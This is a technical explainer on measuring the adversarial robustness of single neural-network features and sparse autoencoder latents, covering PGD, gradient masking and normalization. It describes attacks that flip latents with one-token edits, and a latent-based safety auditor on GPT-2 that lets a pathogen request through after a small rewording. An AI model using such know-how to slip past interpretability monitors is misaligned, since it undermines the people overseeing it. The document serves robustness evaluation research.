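# Why robustness scores for single learned features are fragile, and what could make them reliable

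## What does it mean to score the robustness of one feature?

An image classifier is a neural network that passes an image through a stack of layers and outputs one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. These classifiers make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but an adversary can make them fail by altering a photograph very slightly, often by less than a person can see. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. Such attacks almost always succeed against a network trained without precautions. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) attacked a classifier that was right on 93.0% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and succeeded 99.9% of the time.

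Some research on this failure studies single features inside the network. A feature is a function that takes an input and returns one real number. Scoring its robustness means measuring how much damage an adversary can do to that number.

A robustness score depends on what the adversary is allowed to do. An unrestricted adversary could replace a cat with a dog, and the network would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation set, the set of input changes δ that the adversary may make. It usually contains every δ whose size, or norm, is at most some budget ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value on the usual 0 to 255 scale change by at most 8. For text, the budget tends to be a number of edits. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations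 in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) let the adversary replace or add one token, which is a word or piece of a word.

Researchers partly choose which functions to count as a network's features, and they commonly use the last hidden layer. A long nonlinear computation produces this layer's activations, and a set of linear weights, called the readout, turns them into class scores. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) call this the representation layer and treat each of its units, meaning each coordinate of its activation vector, as one feature.

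### Usefulness and robust usefulness

The standard definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Take a problem with two classes and write the label y as +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature f so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data; multiplying a feature by ten then makes no difference to its scores. The usefulness of f is the average

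E[ y · f(x) ]

over inputs x and their labels. When the two classes are equally common this is the ordinary correlation coefficient between feature and label, and it lies between −1 and 1. (If it comes out negative, −f is the useful feature.) Robust usefulness is the same average with an adversary at work on every input:

E[ inf over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

Here Δ is the perturbation set, and "inf" means the lowest value that any permitted δ can produce. The adversary knows x and y and chooses a new δ for each input to attack this one feature; a different feature would call for a different δ. Robust usefulness resembles a correlation but isn't one, because the scaling comes from the clean inputs and a large enough perturbation budget can push the value below −1.

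A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but a robust usefulness below zero. It points to the right class on clean data but, on average, to the wrong one under attack. Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, and the sign of the total gives the predicted class. They argue that trained networks contain both robust and non-robust features because ordinary training rewards any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not it survives small changes to the input.

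The definitions carry over to more than two classes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) let a feature return one number per class, and they average the number for the true class.

### The linear case

For most features in a deep network nobody can write down the worst δ. For a linear feature it takes a few lines, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, set out in a comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and f(x) = a·x / σ, where a is a list of weights, a·x is the weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and σ is the standard deviation of that sum. Then

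y · f(x + δ) = y · f(x) + y · (a·δ) / σ.

The adversary controls only the last term, and x does not appear in it. The sign of y does not matter either, because whenever δ is within the budget, −δ is too. What remains is to make a·δ as low as possible with a δ of size ε. The answer is −ε‖a‖′, where ‖a‖′ is the dual norm of a: by definition, the largest value a·δ can reach when δ has size one. Hence

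robust usefulness = usefulness − ε‖a‖′ / σ.

A robustness score is incomplete without its perturbation set, because the choice of norm can make a large difference for images. The dual of the L2 norm is the L2 norm itself, and the dual of the L∞ norm is the sum of the absolute weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose one feature reads a single value with weight 1, another spreads equal weights over all 3,072 values with total L2 length 1, and both have the same σ. Under an L2 budget, they lose the same amount. Under an L∞ budget, the spread-out feature loses about 55 times as much (the square root of 3,072), because the adversary can change every value by the full budget at once.

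Goh applied the formula to the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, using as features the directions along which the images vary most, next most, and so on. Under an L2 budget, the loss for such a direction is ε divided by the spread of the data along it. The fine-grained, high-frequency patterns turned out both less useful and less robust, and none of the directions was clearly useful and non-robust. Goh had to build such features, in one case by adding up many weak and fragile ones. The arithmetic of that construction is worth a look. Take a hundred features, each with usefulness 0.1, that have nothing in common except their link to the label. Their sum, rescaled to variance one, has usefulness 0.71. If their weight vectors are at right angles to one another, the L2 loss of the sum is still about 71% of the loss of each part. So usefulness has grown sevenfold and fragility has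 barely shrunk. (Goh's other construction, which mixes a robust useful feature with a fragile useless one, raises doubts about the definition itself.)

A much smaller example has the advantage that every number in it can be checked by hand. Let y be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the input consist of two coordinates:

- x1 = y + noise of variance 1
- x2 = 0.1y + independent noise of variance 0.01

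The adversary can perturb the pair by an L2 distance of at most 0.2. If the feature is x1 alone, the label and the noise each contribute 1 to its variance, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.414. The average of y·x1 is 1, which gives a usefulness of 1/1.414 = 0.707. The weight vector (1, 0) has dual norm 1, so the adversary can reduce usefulness by 0.2/1.414 = 0.141, leaving a robust usefulness of 0.566.

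To produce this number, the adversary uses the whole budget on x1, subtracting 0.2 when y is +1 and adding 0.2 when y is −1, which lowers the average of y·x1 from 1 to 0.8. The feature would become non-robust only at budgets above 1. If the noise is Gaussian, a classifier that uses only the sign of x1 is right on 84.1% of clean inputs and 78.8% of attacked ones. The coordinate x2 is built the same way at a tenth of the size. It is equally useful on clean data, but the effect of the same budget on it depends on its scale.

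### Three quantities under one name

Some people use a feature's "robustness" to mean its activation shift rather than its robust usefulness. The activation shift is the largest change in the feature's value that a permitted input change can cause, regardless of the label. Others mean the distance to a flip, which is the size of the smallest input change that reverses the feature's sign or, for a unit that is either active or silent, switches it on or off.

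| Quantity | Definition | Uses the label? | Value for a linear feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust usefulness | average over inputs of the lowest y·f(x + δ) within the budget | yes | usefulness − ε‖a‖′/σ |
| Activation shift | largest distance between f(x + δ) and f(x) within the budget | no | ε‖a‖′/σ |
| Distance to a flip | size of the smallest δ that changes the sign of f, or its on/off state | no | absolute value of a·x, divided by ‖a‖′ |

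For linear features, robust usefulness equals usefulness minus activation shift. For other features, it is at least usefulness minus the average shift, because an adversary who lowers y·f(x) by some amount must move f by that amount. It can be much higher than this bound. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so an adversary cannot lower a unit that is already at zero, even if they could raise it a lot.

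The three quantities can rank the same features differently. A linear feature with usefulness 0.9 and shift 0.3 has a robust usefulness of 0.6, compared with 0.1 for a feature with usefulness 0.2 and shift 0.1, but it does worse on activation shift. A unit that an adversary can push from 5 down to 3 shifts twenty times as far as one that goes from 0.1 to 0, but only the second unit switches off. A feature that tracks something irrelevant, such as the colour of a photograph's border, may take a very large change to flip, although its robust usefulness is zero at best. By contrast, x1 has a robust usefulness of 0.566, even though, with Gaussian noise, its value is close enough to zero on about one input in ten for the adversary to reverse its sign.

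A unit that returns the same number for every input is worthless, even though no attack can shift or flip it. This matters because activation shift is the easiest of the three to compute and has been popular. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2019) defines the "vulnerability" of a feature as the expected distance between its values on clean and adversarial inputs, and notes that removing features brings this quantity to zero. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) averages the same kind of difference over a whole channel of a convolutional network. In both papers the adversarial inputs come from attacks on the classifier's answer, and an input that fools the classifier need not be the one that moves a given unit most. The measured average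 is then smaller than the unit's worst-case shift.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the adversary with fog, noise and other natural corruptions, and divides the change in the feature by the change in the image. The paper states that this definition does not consider any effect on predictions.

Distance to a flip is a natural measure of robustness for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sparse combination of many learned features, called latents. Only a few latents are active on any given input, and people use the active ones to interpret it, so Li and colleagues count an attack on a single latent as a success when the latent switches on or off. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, study a design that keeps only the k highest-scoring latents, and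 they measure how far an active latent's score lies above the cutoff. In the language model GPT-2, when the text was paraphrased, latents nearest the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases and those farthest from it in 0.6%. This margin is a distance in activation, which is much easier to compute than a distance in input space. The paraphrases were not chosen to make latents drop out, so the percentages describe typical changes, and an adversary could do worse.

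Papers define "sensitivity" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Zhang and colleagues use it for the average change, so a high value is bad. Huang and colleagues use it for the probability that a latent stays active under paraphrase, so a high value is good. Suri and Evans use it for the smallest change to a unit's own output that makes the network misclassify an unchanged input.

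### What the scores are for

One purpose of scoring a feature's robustness is to explain why networks are vulnerable to small perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To people, the new training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still did well on unmodified test images, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

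Researchers still use the definitions and the experiment in 2026. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the procedure on five medical collections. Their network reached 59.24% balanced accuracy on PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would give 50%. They ask whether a physician should trust a prediction based on such fragile patterns. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) connects non-robust features to the privacy of training data.

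These experiments are good evidence that the data contain fragile, predictive signal. They do not score any particular unit, and a low score for a unit would not establish how the network fails. Crawford and colleagues find that weak attacks often exploit quirks of one trained copy of a network, with no predictive feature involved. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, applied the definitions to small drone-detection networks and concluded that training can also produce features that are neither robust nor useful.

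Engineers also use the scores to decide which units to keep. Madaan and colleagues learn masks that remove units with large shifts. Zhang and colleagues train the network to hold its most sensitive units steady. Yang and colleagues keep the steadier half of the units they select and replace the other half with altered copies of the ones they keep. On ResNet-50, a common image classifier, their method lowered the average error measure on corrupted images from 78.1 to 75.3, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 75.7% to 74.5%. All three groups report more robust networks.

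Suri and Evans hoped for the same result but did not get it. When they removed the 20% of features that their measure ranked as most sensitive, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the features, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. Their formula suggests why. In the representation layer, the change in a unit needed to flip the answer equals the gap between two class scores divided by the difference between the unit's readout weights for those classes. For a given input and rival class, the gap is the same for every unit, so the ranking depends only on the readout weights. Their measure therefore identifies the units the classifier relies on most, which are not necessarily the units an adversary can change most.

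The newest use of robustness scores is judging whether an interpretable feature deserves trust. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a safety auditor who blocks a request because the active latents indicate "culture" in the sense of growing a pathogen. After a minor change of wording, the latents indicate workplace culture, and the auditor allows the request. In their tests on GPT-2, the twenty strongest latents before and after one word was swapped for a synonym had an overlap of only 0.27 in the worst layer, where 1 means identical sets.

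It is less clear how much of this is due to flaws in the latents. Ladner and Althoff point out that 21% of these small rewordings also changed GPT-2's predicted next token, and a latent that tracks a real change in the model is working correctly. Li and colleagues, using other models, found that their attacks altered the latents while the broad topic of the text remained readable from the model's own activations, so more of the fault there lies with the autoencoder.

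All of these uses inherit three weaknesses in the scores. First, outside the linear case, the worst δ has to be found by search, and a feature can score well because the search was poor. Second, the scores depend on units of measurement. Doubling a ReLU unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights doubles the unit's activation shift without changing any of the network's outputs, and normalizing the features does not remove every effect of scale. Third, the scores depend on the choice of axes. A layer's activations form a vector, and scoring the layer unit by unit measures that vector along one particular set of coordinates, although the readout can combine them in any direction.

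## Why does an attack only give an upper bound on a feature's robustness?

Outside the linear case, researchers search for the input change that most damages the feature and record the feature's value at the worst one they find. This value is called an attack bound, and if it is wrong, it overstates the feature's robustness.

### The direction of the error

Take one input x with label y, and let v be the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) that any δ in the perturbation set can produce. A search returns one particular change, δ̂. Because δ̂ belongs to the set, y·f(x + δ̂) cannot be lower than v. This holds for every input, so it also holds for the average:

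E[ y · f(x + δ̂) ] ≥ E[ inf over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

The left side is the measured score and the right side is the true robust usefulness. Activation shift works the same way: a search can miss the largest change in a feature's value but cannot exceed it, so it understates the shift. And if a search finds a change of size 0.3 that flips a feature, the distance to a flip is at most 0.3. A poor search always makes the feature look better than it is. (Testing on a finite sample of images adds an error of its own, which can go either way.)

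The feature x1 from the two-coordinate example has a usefulness of 0.707 and, with a budget of 0.2, a robust usefulness of 0.566. An adversary who uses only half the budget on x1 measures 0.636. An adversary who uses the whole budget on x2 measures 0.707 and might conclude that x1 is perfectly robust.

Random noise is a poor form of attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a few hundred samples can be enough to estimate average behaviour but not the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Most attacks therefore follow the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes.

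### A search aimed at one feature

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, set out the general form of such attacks on a classifier. To attack a single feature, the adversary puts the feature's value in place of the classifier's loss:

1. Start from δ = 0, or from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of y·f(x + δ) with respect to the input.
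3. Move δ a small step in the direction that lowers the value. Under an L∞ budget, every pixel value usually moves by the same amount, up or down; under an L2 budget, δ moves along the gradient itself.
4. Project δ back into the perturbation set. Under an L∞ budget, this means cutting any pixel change larger than ε back to ε; under an L2 budget, it means shrinking δ to length ε if it has grown longer. Pixel values must also stay in their valid range.
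5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and keep the lowest value found anywhere along the path.

Measuring activation shift takes two runs, one that raises the feature and one that lowers it. The larger change counts.

If the feature is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step of the right size finds the exact worst case. One step can miss it when the feature is curved. Consider the feature x − 5x² at x = 0, with a budget of 0.2. An adversary who wants to raise it sees a slope of 1 and takes the full step to x = 0.2, where the value is 0. The value is higher at x = 0.1, where it is 0.05. Several smaller steps would have found that point, if the adversary kept the best one along the way.

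Searching for each feature separately takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 images, a layer of 512 units, 100 steps and two directions, PGD needs about 102 million gradient computations, while an attack on the classifier with the same images and steps needs 100,000. The amount of computation explains many of the shortcuts in published scores.

### The searches behind published scores

The cheapest shortcut is to reuse adversarial examples made against the classifier, as Zhang and colleagues do. If F(x) is the unit's output on image x, a map of d numbers in a convolutional network, their neuron sensitivity is

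(1/N) · Σ (1/d) · ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ′)‖₁

The sum runs over N images, xᵢ′ is the adversarial version of image xᵢ, and the L1 norm adds up the absolute differences. In their CIFAR-10 analysis, the adversarial versions come from ten steps of PGD.

The target of an attack can change how fragile a feature looks. Suppose unit A copies one input coordinate, unit B copies another, and the readout computes the gap between two class scores as A + 0.1·B. An L2 budget of ε is enough to move either unit by ε. But the best attack on the score gap divides the budget in proportion to the readout weights, so it moves A by 0.995ε and B by only 0.0995ε. Neuron sensitivity therefore makes A look ten times as fragile as B, although the two are equally easy to move.

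This complicates one of Zhang and colleagues' findings. They ranked units by sensitivity and by contribution to the wrong answer (the unit's activation times its readout weight), and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 on CIFAR-10. Some of that correlation may come from the choice of attack, because an attack on a class score pushes hardest on the units with the largest readout weights.

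*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless adopts the formula as one of its 23 robustness metrics, and again computes it on PGD examples. An earlier score, in *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018), is the squared change in each normalized feature, also averaged over adversarial examples.

A better search attacks each feature separately. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) does this with a single gradient step per feature. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) goes further by running PGD to maximize one component of the representation layer. It does so to visualize what the component responds to, and it describes the result as a local maximum. Running many steps from several starting points and keeping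 the best result raises the chance of finding the global maximum.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on the feature's depth in the network. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) scores every kernel in the second layer of a network. Each kernel's input is a patch of only 10 by 10 pixels, so the adversary has far fewer values to choose than for a deep unit that depends on the whole image.

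### How a weak search reorders features

The search falls short by different amounts for different features, so the scores can rank features in the wrong order as well as overstate their robustness. Each feature's measured shift is at most its true shift, but we can't infer from this which of two features has the larger true shift.

At x = 0, the unit ReLU(10x − 1) has a pre-activation (the value inside the brackets) of −1, so it outputs 0. The output stays at 0 after any very small change in x, so the gradient is exactly zero. A gradient attack that starts at x = 0 therefore has no direction to follow and finds no shift. But if the adversary can change x by up to 0.2, the largest possible shift is 1, because the pre-activation at x = 0.2 is 1.

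The feature 0.5x has a true shift of 0.1, which the attack finds exactly. The attack therefore ranks 0.5x as more fragile than the ReLU unit, even though the ReLU unit's true shift is ten times as large.

| Search | Shift found for ReLU(10x − 1) | Shift found for 0.5x | Looks more fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps from x = 0, any number | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5x |
| Gradient steps from ten random starts | 1 in 94% of runs, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | usually the ReLU unit |
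| Gradient steps on the pre-activation | 1 | 0.1 | the ReLU unit |
| True value | 1 | 0.1 | the ReLU unit |

Random starts work here because the unit is active for x above 0.1, a quarter of the permitted range. They work much less well on images. Suppose a unit responds to one direction in the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and turns on only when the image moves at least half the L2 budget along that direction. A random start within the budget typically moves the image about 1/55 of the budget (one standard deviation) along any given direction. The unit's threshold is about 28 standard deviations away, so no realistic number of random starts would reach it.

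Attacking the pre-activation is a better remedy. Its gradient in the example is 10 everywhere, and because a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, the change that raises the pre-activation most also raises the unit most. But this only avoids the zero gradient caused by the unit's own ReLU. In a deep network, inactive units in earlier layers can still make the pre-activation's gradient with respect to the pixels small or zero.

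This error favours features that are usually off. If a unit's true shift is 1 on every image but the unit is off on 95% of them, an attack that starts from the clean image and gets stuck whenever the unit is off will measure an average shift of at most 0.05. A linear feature's measured shift isn't reduced in this way. Gradient attacks can therefore make a layer's sparsest features look like its most robust ones only because they are sparse.

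The same unevenness appears between whole networks. Guo and colleagues tested several defended classifiers on CIFAR-10 with PGD and with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered one network's measured accuracy from 55.5% to 50.3%, but another's only from 35.1% to 34.5%.

### Sparse autoencoders and text

The problem is worse for latents in a sparse autoencoder because they are inactive on most inputs by design. Their activation function also varies. Ladner and Althoff note that the autoencoders available for GPT-2 use ReLU, those in Gemma Scope use JumpReLU, and those in Llama Scope use TopK.

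A JumpReLU latent outputs zero until its pre-activation passes a learned threshold, and above the threshold it outputs the pre-activation. With a threshold of 1, a pre-activation of 0.99 gives 0 and one of 1.01 gives 1.01. The gradient does not reflect this jump. It is zero below the threshold, and above it the gradient indicates only a gradual change, even when the latent is about to drop to zero. Attacking the pre-activation works here for the same reason as with ReLU.

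TopK needs a different substitute because whether it keeps a latent depends on the other latents' scores. Suppose the autoencoder keeps two latents and the three highest scores are 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9. The latent at 2.0 drops out if its own score falls below 1.9 or if the third latent's score rises above 2.0. The gradient of its own value doesn't capture changes in the third latent's score, so a search should target the gap between the latent's score and the cutoff. This gap can be tiny. Huang and colleagues found that the last latent kept and the first one rejected were less than 0.01 apart on about 10% of examples when their GPT-2 autoencoders kept 32 latents, and on 54% when they kept 128.

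Text adds a further obstacle because tokens are discrete. An adversary can change an image slightly in any direction, but can only change a token by replacing it with another. The adversary can use gradients to find promising replacements, but then has to try them out.

Li and colleagues adapted a search of this kind to sparse autoencoders for three language models: Gemma 2 in two sizes, with JumpReLU latents, and Llama 3 8B, with TopK latents. For each combination of model, autoencoder and dataset, they used 200 pairs of unrelated texts. Each attack could change the first text by only one token. Some attacks tried to move the whole set of active latents away from the original set or towards the second text's set. Others tried to switch a single chosen latent on or off. Neither goal has a usable gradient, so the search followed the gradients of smooth functions of the pre-activations and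 checked the results on the latents themselves.

Their main results come from the larger Gemma model. One token could reduce the overlap with the original set of active latents to between 20% and 30%, or nearly double the overlap with the unrelated text. The attacks could also switch more than 60% of the selected latents individually, and about 90% in the tests that switched latents off.

Li and colleagues also tried a much weaker search. They had another language model write 50 versions of each text with one token replaced by a synonym. The synonyms reduced the average overlap to about 69% in the same autoencoder, but they did not switch any of the selected latents on or off. If this had been the only test, the individual latents would have seemed completely stable. The one-token adversary may also choose synonyms, so the result is a valid but very loose upper bound on robustness to that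 adversary.

Even the stronger search probably understates the problem. The success rates average over separate attacks at each position in the text, whereas a real adversary would choose the best position. Each attack on a single latent also tested at most 1,000 candidates, in ten rounds of 100. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 1% of the possible replacements at one position. Li and colleagues expect more computing power to make the attack stronger. If the attack can replace only one token, someone could find the exact worst case by trying every replacement. A text of 20 tokens has about two million one-token replacements under that vocabulary, and running the model on each would give the values of all the latents at once.

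Attacks that tried to activate the latents with the lowest activations never succeeded. Li and colleagues think that most of these latents are probably dead, meaning that no input activates them. That is plausible, but the attacks would also have failed if the search had missed inputs that do activate them. Finding any text that activates a latent, however much it differs from the original, would show that the latent isn't dead.

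### Gradient masking

Researchers who study whole classifiers have repeatedly run into this problem, which they call gradient masking. The network still has adversarial examples, but its gradients don't help an attack find them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one major machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking their gradients. Some contained steps with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. When a step had no useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but computed the gradient as if the step were a similar, smooth one. With this and related techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. A network trained on adversarial examples,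 which did not mask its gradients, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

A score called CLEVER was proposed to avoid the problem of weak attacks by estimating robustness without running an attack. It samples gradients at random points near an input, uses them to estimate the steepest slope there, and from that estimates how far the input must move before the answer can change. The result is meant to be a lower bound on that distance.

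*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not guaranteed to be a bound. In Goodfellow's example, every input value is rounded to one of 255 levels per unit interval before it enters the network. The network behaves almost exactly as before, but its output now changes in steps and is flat between them. CLEVER's random samples land on the flat parts, where the slope is zero, so the network appears extremely robust.

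Several of CLEVER's designers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) that the user knows how the network works and can replace the staircase with a smooth function when computing gradients. They tested this on a large image classifier. For the class most easily confused with the right one, the average score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so the rounding no longer inflated the score. This answers the specific example if the user knows where the flat part is, but the slope is still estimated from samples rather than proved. An inactive ReLU unit causes the same problem without an added staircase, because its estimated slope is zero if every sampled point leaves it off.

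Evaluations continued to overstate robustness even after better advice was available. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen newer defences with attacks designed for each, and according to Pintor and colleagues, all thirteen were less robust than first reported. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still described the problems with current evaluations as mainly methodological.

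Per-feature scores are probably worse, because nobody can design a separate attack for each of 100,000 latents. The people who broke these defences read the papers and the code, looked for a weakness, and built an attack to exploit it. Anyone scoring a whole layer has to use one automatic search with the same settings for every latent, and Carlini and colleagues warn that default settings are not enough even for a single classifier.

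### Detecting a failed search

Some checks can also run automatically. Pintor and colleagues propose six indicators that an attack on a classifier has failed, and most of them also apply to attacks on features.

The attack's search should flag every input where the gradient is zero, since a reported shift of zero there may mean only that the search never moved. It should also return the best point on its path. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point instead, even when an earlier one had succeeded.

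Another indicator is whether the search ran for enough steps. Pintor and colleagues treat a search as unfinished if its last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. They mention two defences whose flawed evaluations used only seven and ten steps of PGD. Zhang and colleagues also used ten steps to compute their neuron sensitivities. For a feature, the remedy is to continue the search until the value stops changing, then repeat it from other starting points.

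If the search uses a smooth substitute for the feature, the final score must still be computed on the real feature. Pintor and colleagues flag attacks that succeed against the substitute but fail against the target. For a TopK latent, this would happen if the search lowered the latent's score but lowered the scores of competing latents just as much, leaving it in the top k.

Varying the perturbation budget is another way to test an attack. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack on a classifier should always succeed, because the adversary can replace the image with one from another class. Likewise, an unlimited search for a high feature value should find one at least as high as the feature's maximum on the dataset. The measured shift should also never fall as the budget grows, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

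Gradient-free search is a useful check because flat regions do not affect it in the same way. Guo and colleagues recommend adding such attacks when testing classifiers. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack does not. A version of this test for features takes very little computation, because running the network once on a perturbed image gives the value of every unit in the layer. A perturbation made for one unit can therefore be tested on all the others. If it moves another unit further than that unit's own search did, that search missed a stronger perturbation.

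Testing a search on a problem with a known answer also helps. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) modifies the classifier so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then checks whether the attack finds them. For features, the test can use units such as ReLU(10x − 1), whose true shift is easy to calculate. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and looks for metrics that would reveal it without a custom attack. Such a metric would suit a layer with thousands of features, some of which mask their gradients much more than others.

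Most uses of these scores depend on the order of the features, so that order needs testing. A researcher can rank the features after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps to check whether the ranking still depends on how long the search runs. Even a ranking that has settled can be wrong. With PGD from x = 0, for example, ReLU(10x − 1) ranks below 0.5x after ten steps and after ten thousand. The ranking should therefore also hold under other kinds of search, such as one that follows gradients of the unit's pre-activation instead of the unit, or one that uses no gradients. A stronger attack might still lower the score after all these checks, as Pintor and colleagues say of their own indicators.

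## How do activation scale and normalization change the ranking?

Ranking features by their worst-case activation shifts can give an arbitrary order, even if the search finds the exact worst case for every feature. This is because a ReLU unit's activations have no natural scale and can be scaled up or down without changing what the network computes.

### The rescaling symmetry

Suppose a unit computes h = ReLU(w·u + b), where u is the activation vector of the previous layer, w holds the incoming weights and b is a constant. The next layer multiplies h by the outgoing weights v. We can multiply w and b by any positive number α and divide v by α.

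ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α. The unit now outputs αh, and the next layer receives (v/α)·αh = v·h, as before, so the network's output is the same on every input.

The unit's activation shift does change, because every difference between two of its values is multiplied by α. A shift of s becomes αs, so unless s is zero, we can choose α to make the shift any positive number. Each unit can have its own α, so we can give the units of a layer any positive shifts, in any order. Suppose two units have shifts of 0.3 and 0.1. If we rescale the second with α = 30, its shift becomes 3, and it goes from appearing three times as robust as the first to appearing ten times as fragile, even though the network's adversarial examples are the same.

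Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used the same symmetry in a debate about flat minima. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, which is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Some researchers thought flatness explained why networks do well on new data. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. They note that the symmetry also holds for convolutional layers and some relatives of ReLU.

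Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which pulls each unit towards a particular scale α. For one unit, leaving b aside, the penalty is proportional to α²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/α², which is lowest when the incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length. This scale has nothing to do with the adversary, so it gives no reason to trust the raw shifts.

### The second feature of the running example

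A difference in scale sometimes matters. In the two-coordinate example, x2 is 0.1y plus noise of variance 0.01. The label and the noise each contribute 0.01 to its variance, so its standard deviation is √0.02, or 0.1414. The average of y·x2 is 0.1, so x2's usefulness is 0.1/0.1414 = 0.707, the same as x1's. An adversary with a budget of 0.2 can shift either coordinate by 0.2.

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
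| Raw shift | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.414 | 0.1414 |
| Usefulness | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Shift divided by standard deviation | 0.141 | 1.414 |
| Robust usefulness | 0.566 | −0.707 |
| Accuracy of the sign, clean (Gaussian noise) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy of the sign, attacked (Gaussian noise) | 78.8% | 15.9% |

The attack moves the average of y·x2 from 0.1 to −0.1, so x2 is a useful, non-robust feature. Raw shift does not distinguish the two features.

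This difference is real because the adversary's budget is in the same units as x1 and x2. However, the network can then scale x2 by an arbitrary factor. Multiplying x2 by 10 makes the raw shift 2, while multiplying it by 0.01 makes the raw shift 0.002. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation of the rescaled x2 gives 1.414 in both cases.

### What each normalizer breaks

Besides the standard deviation, the shift can be divided by the unit's mean activation, its maximum activation, or its clean value on the same input. It can also be multiplied by the unit's readout weight. All five normalizers cancel α, because the shift and the four divisors scale with α, while the readout weight scales with 1/α.

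Different normalizations still produce different rankings. Suppose a dense unit outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, while a sparse unit outputs 1 on one input in 100. An adversary can shift the dense unit by 0.2 and the sparse unit by 0.1 on every input. The dense unit's readout weight is 1 and the sparse unit's is 4.

| Score | Dense unit | Sparse unit | Changes under rescaling? | Changes if we add a constant to the feature? |
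|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shift | 0.2 | 0.1 | yes | no |
| Shift ÷ standard deviation | 0.4 | 1.0 | no | no |
| Shift ÷ mean | 0.4 | 10 | no | yes |
| Shift ÷ maximum | 0.2 | 0.1 | no | yes |
| Shift ÷ clean value | undefined on 50% of inputs | undefined on 99% of inputs | no | yes |
| Shift × readout weight | 0.2 | 0.4 | no | no |

The last column matters because adding a constant is as harmless as rescaling. The next layer can subtract the constant's effect. Adding 1 to the dense unit raises its mean from 0.5 to 1.5 and lowers its shift divided by the mean from 0.4 to 0.13. A ReLU unit has a natural zero, which is its output when inactive, but a direction in activation space or the output of a convolution before its ReLU may not have one.

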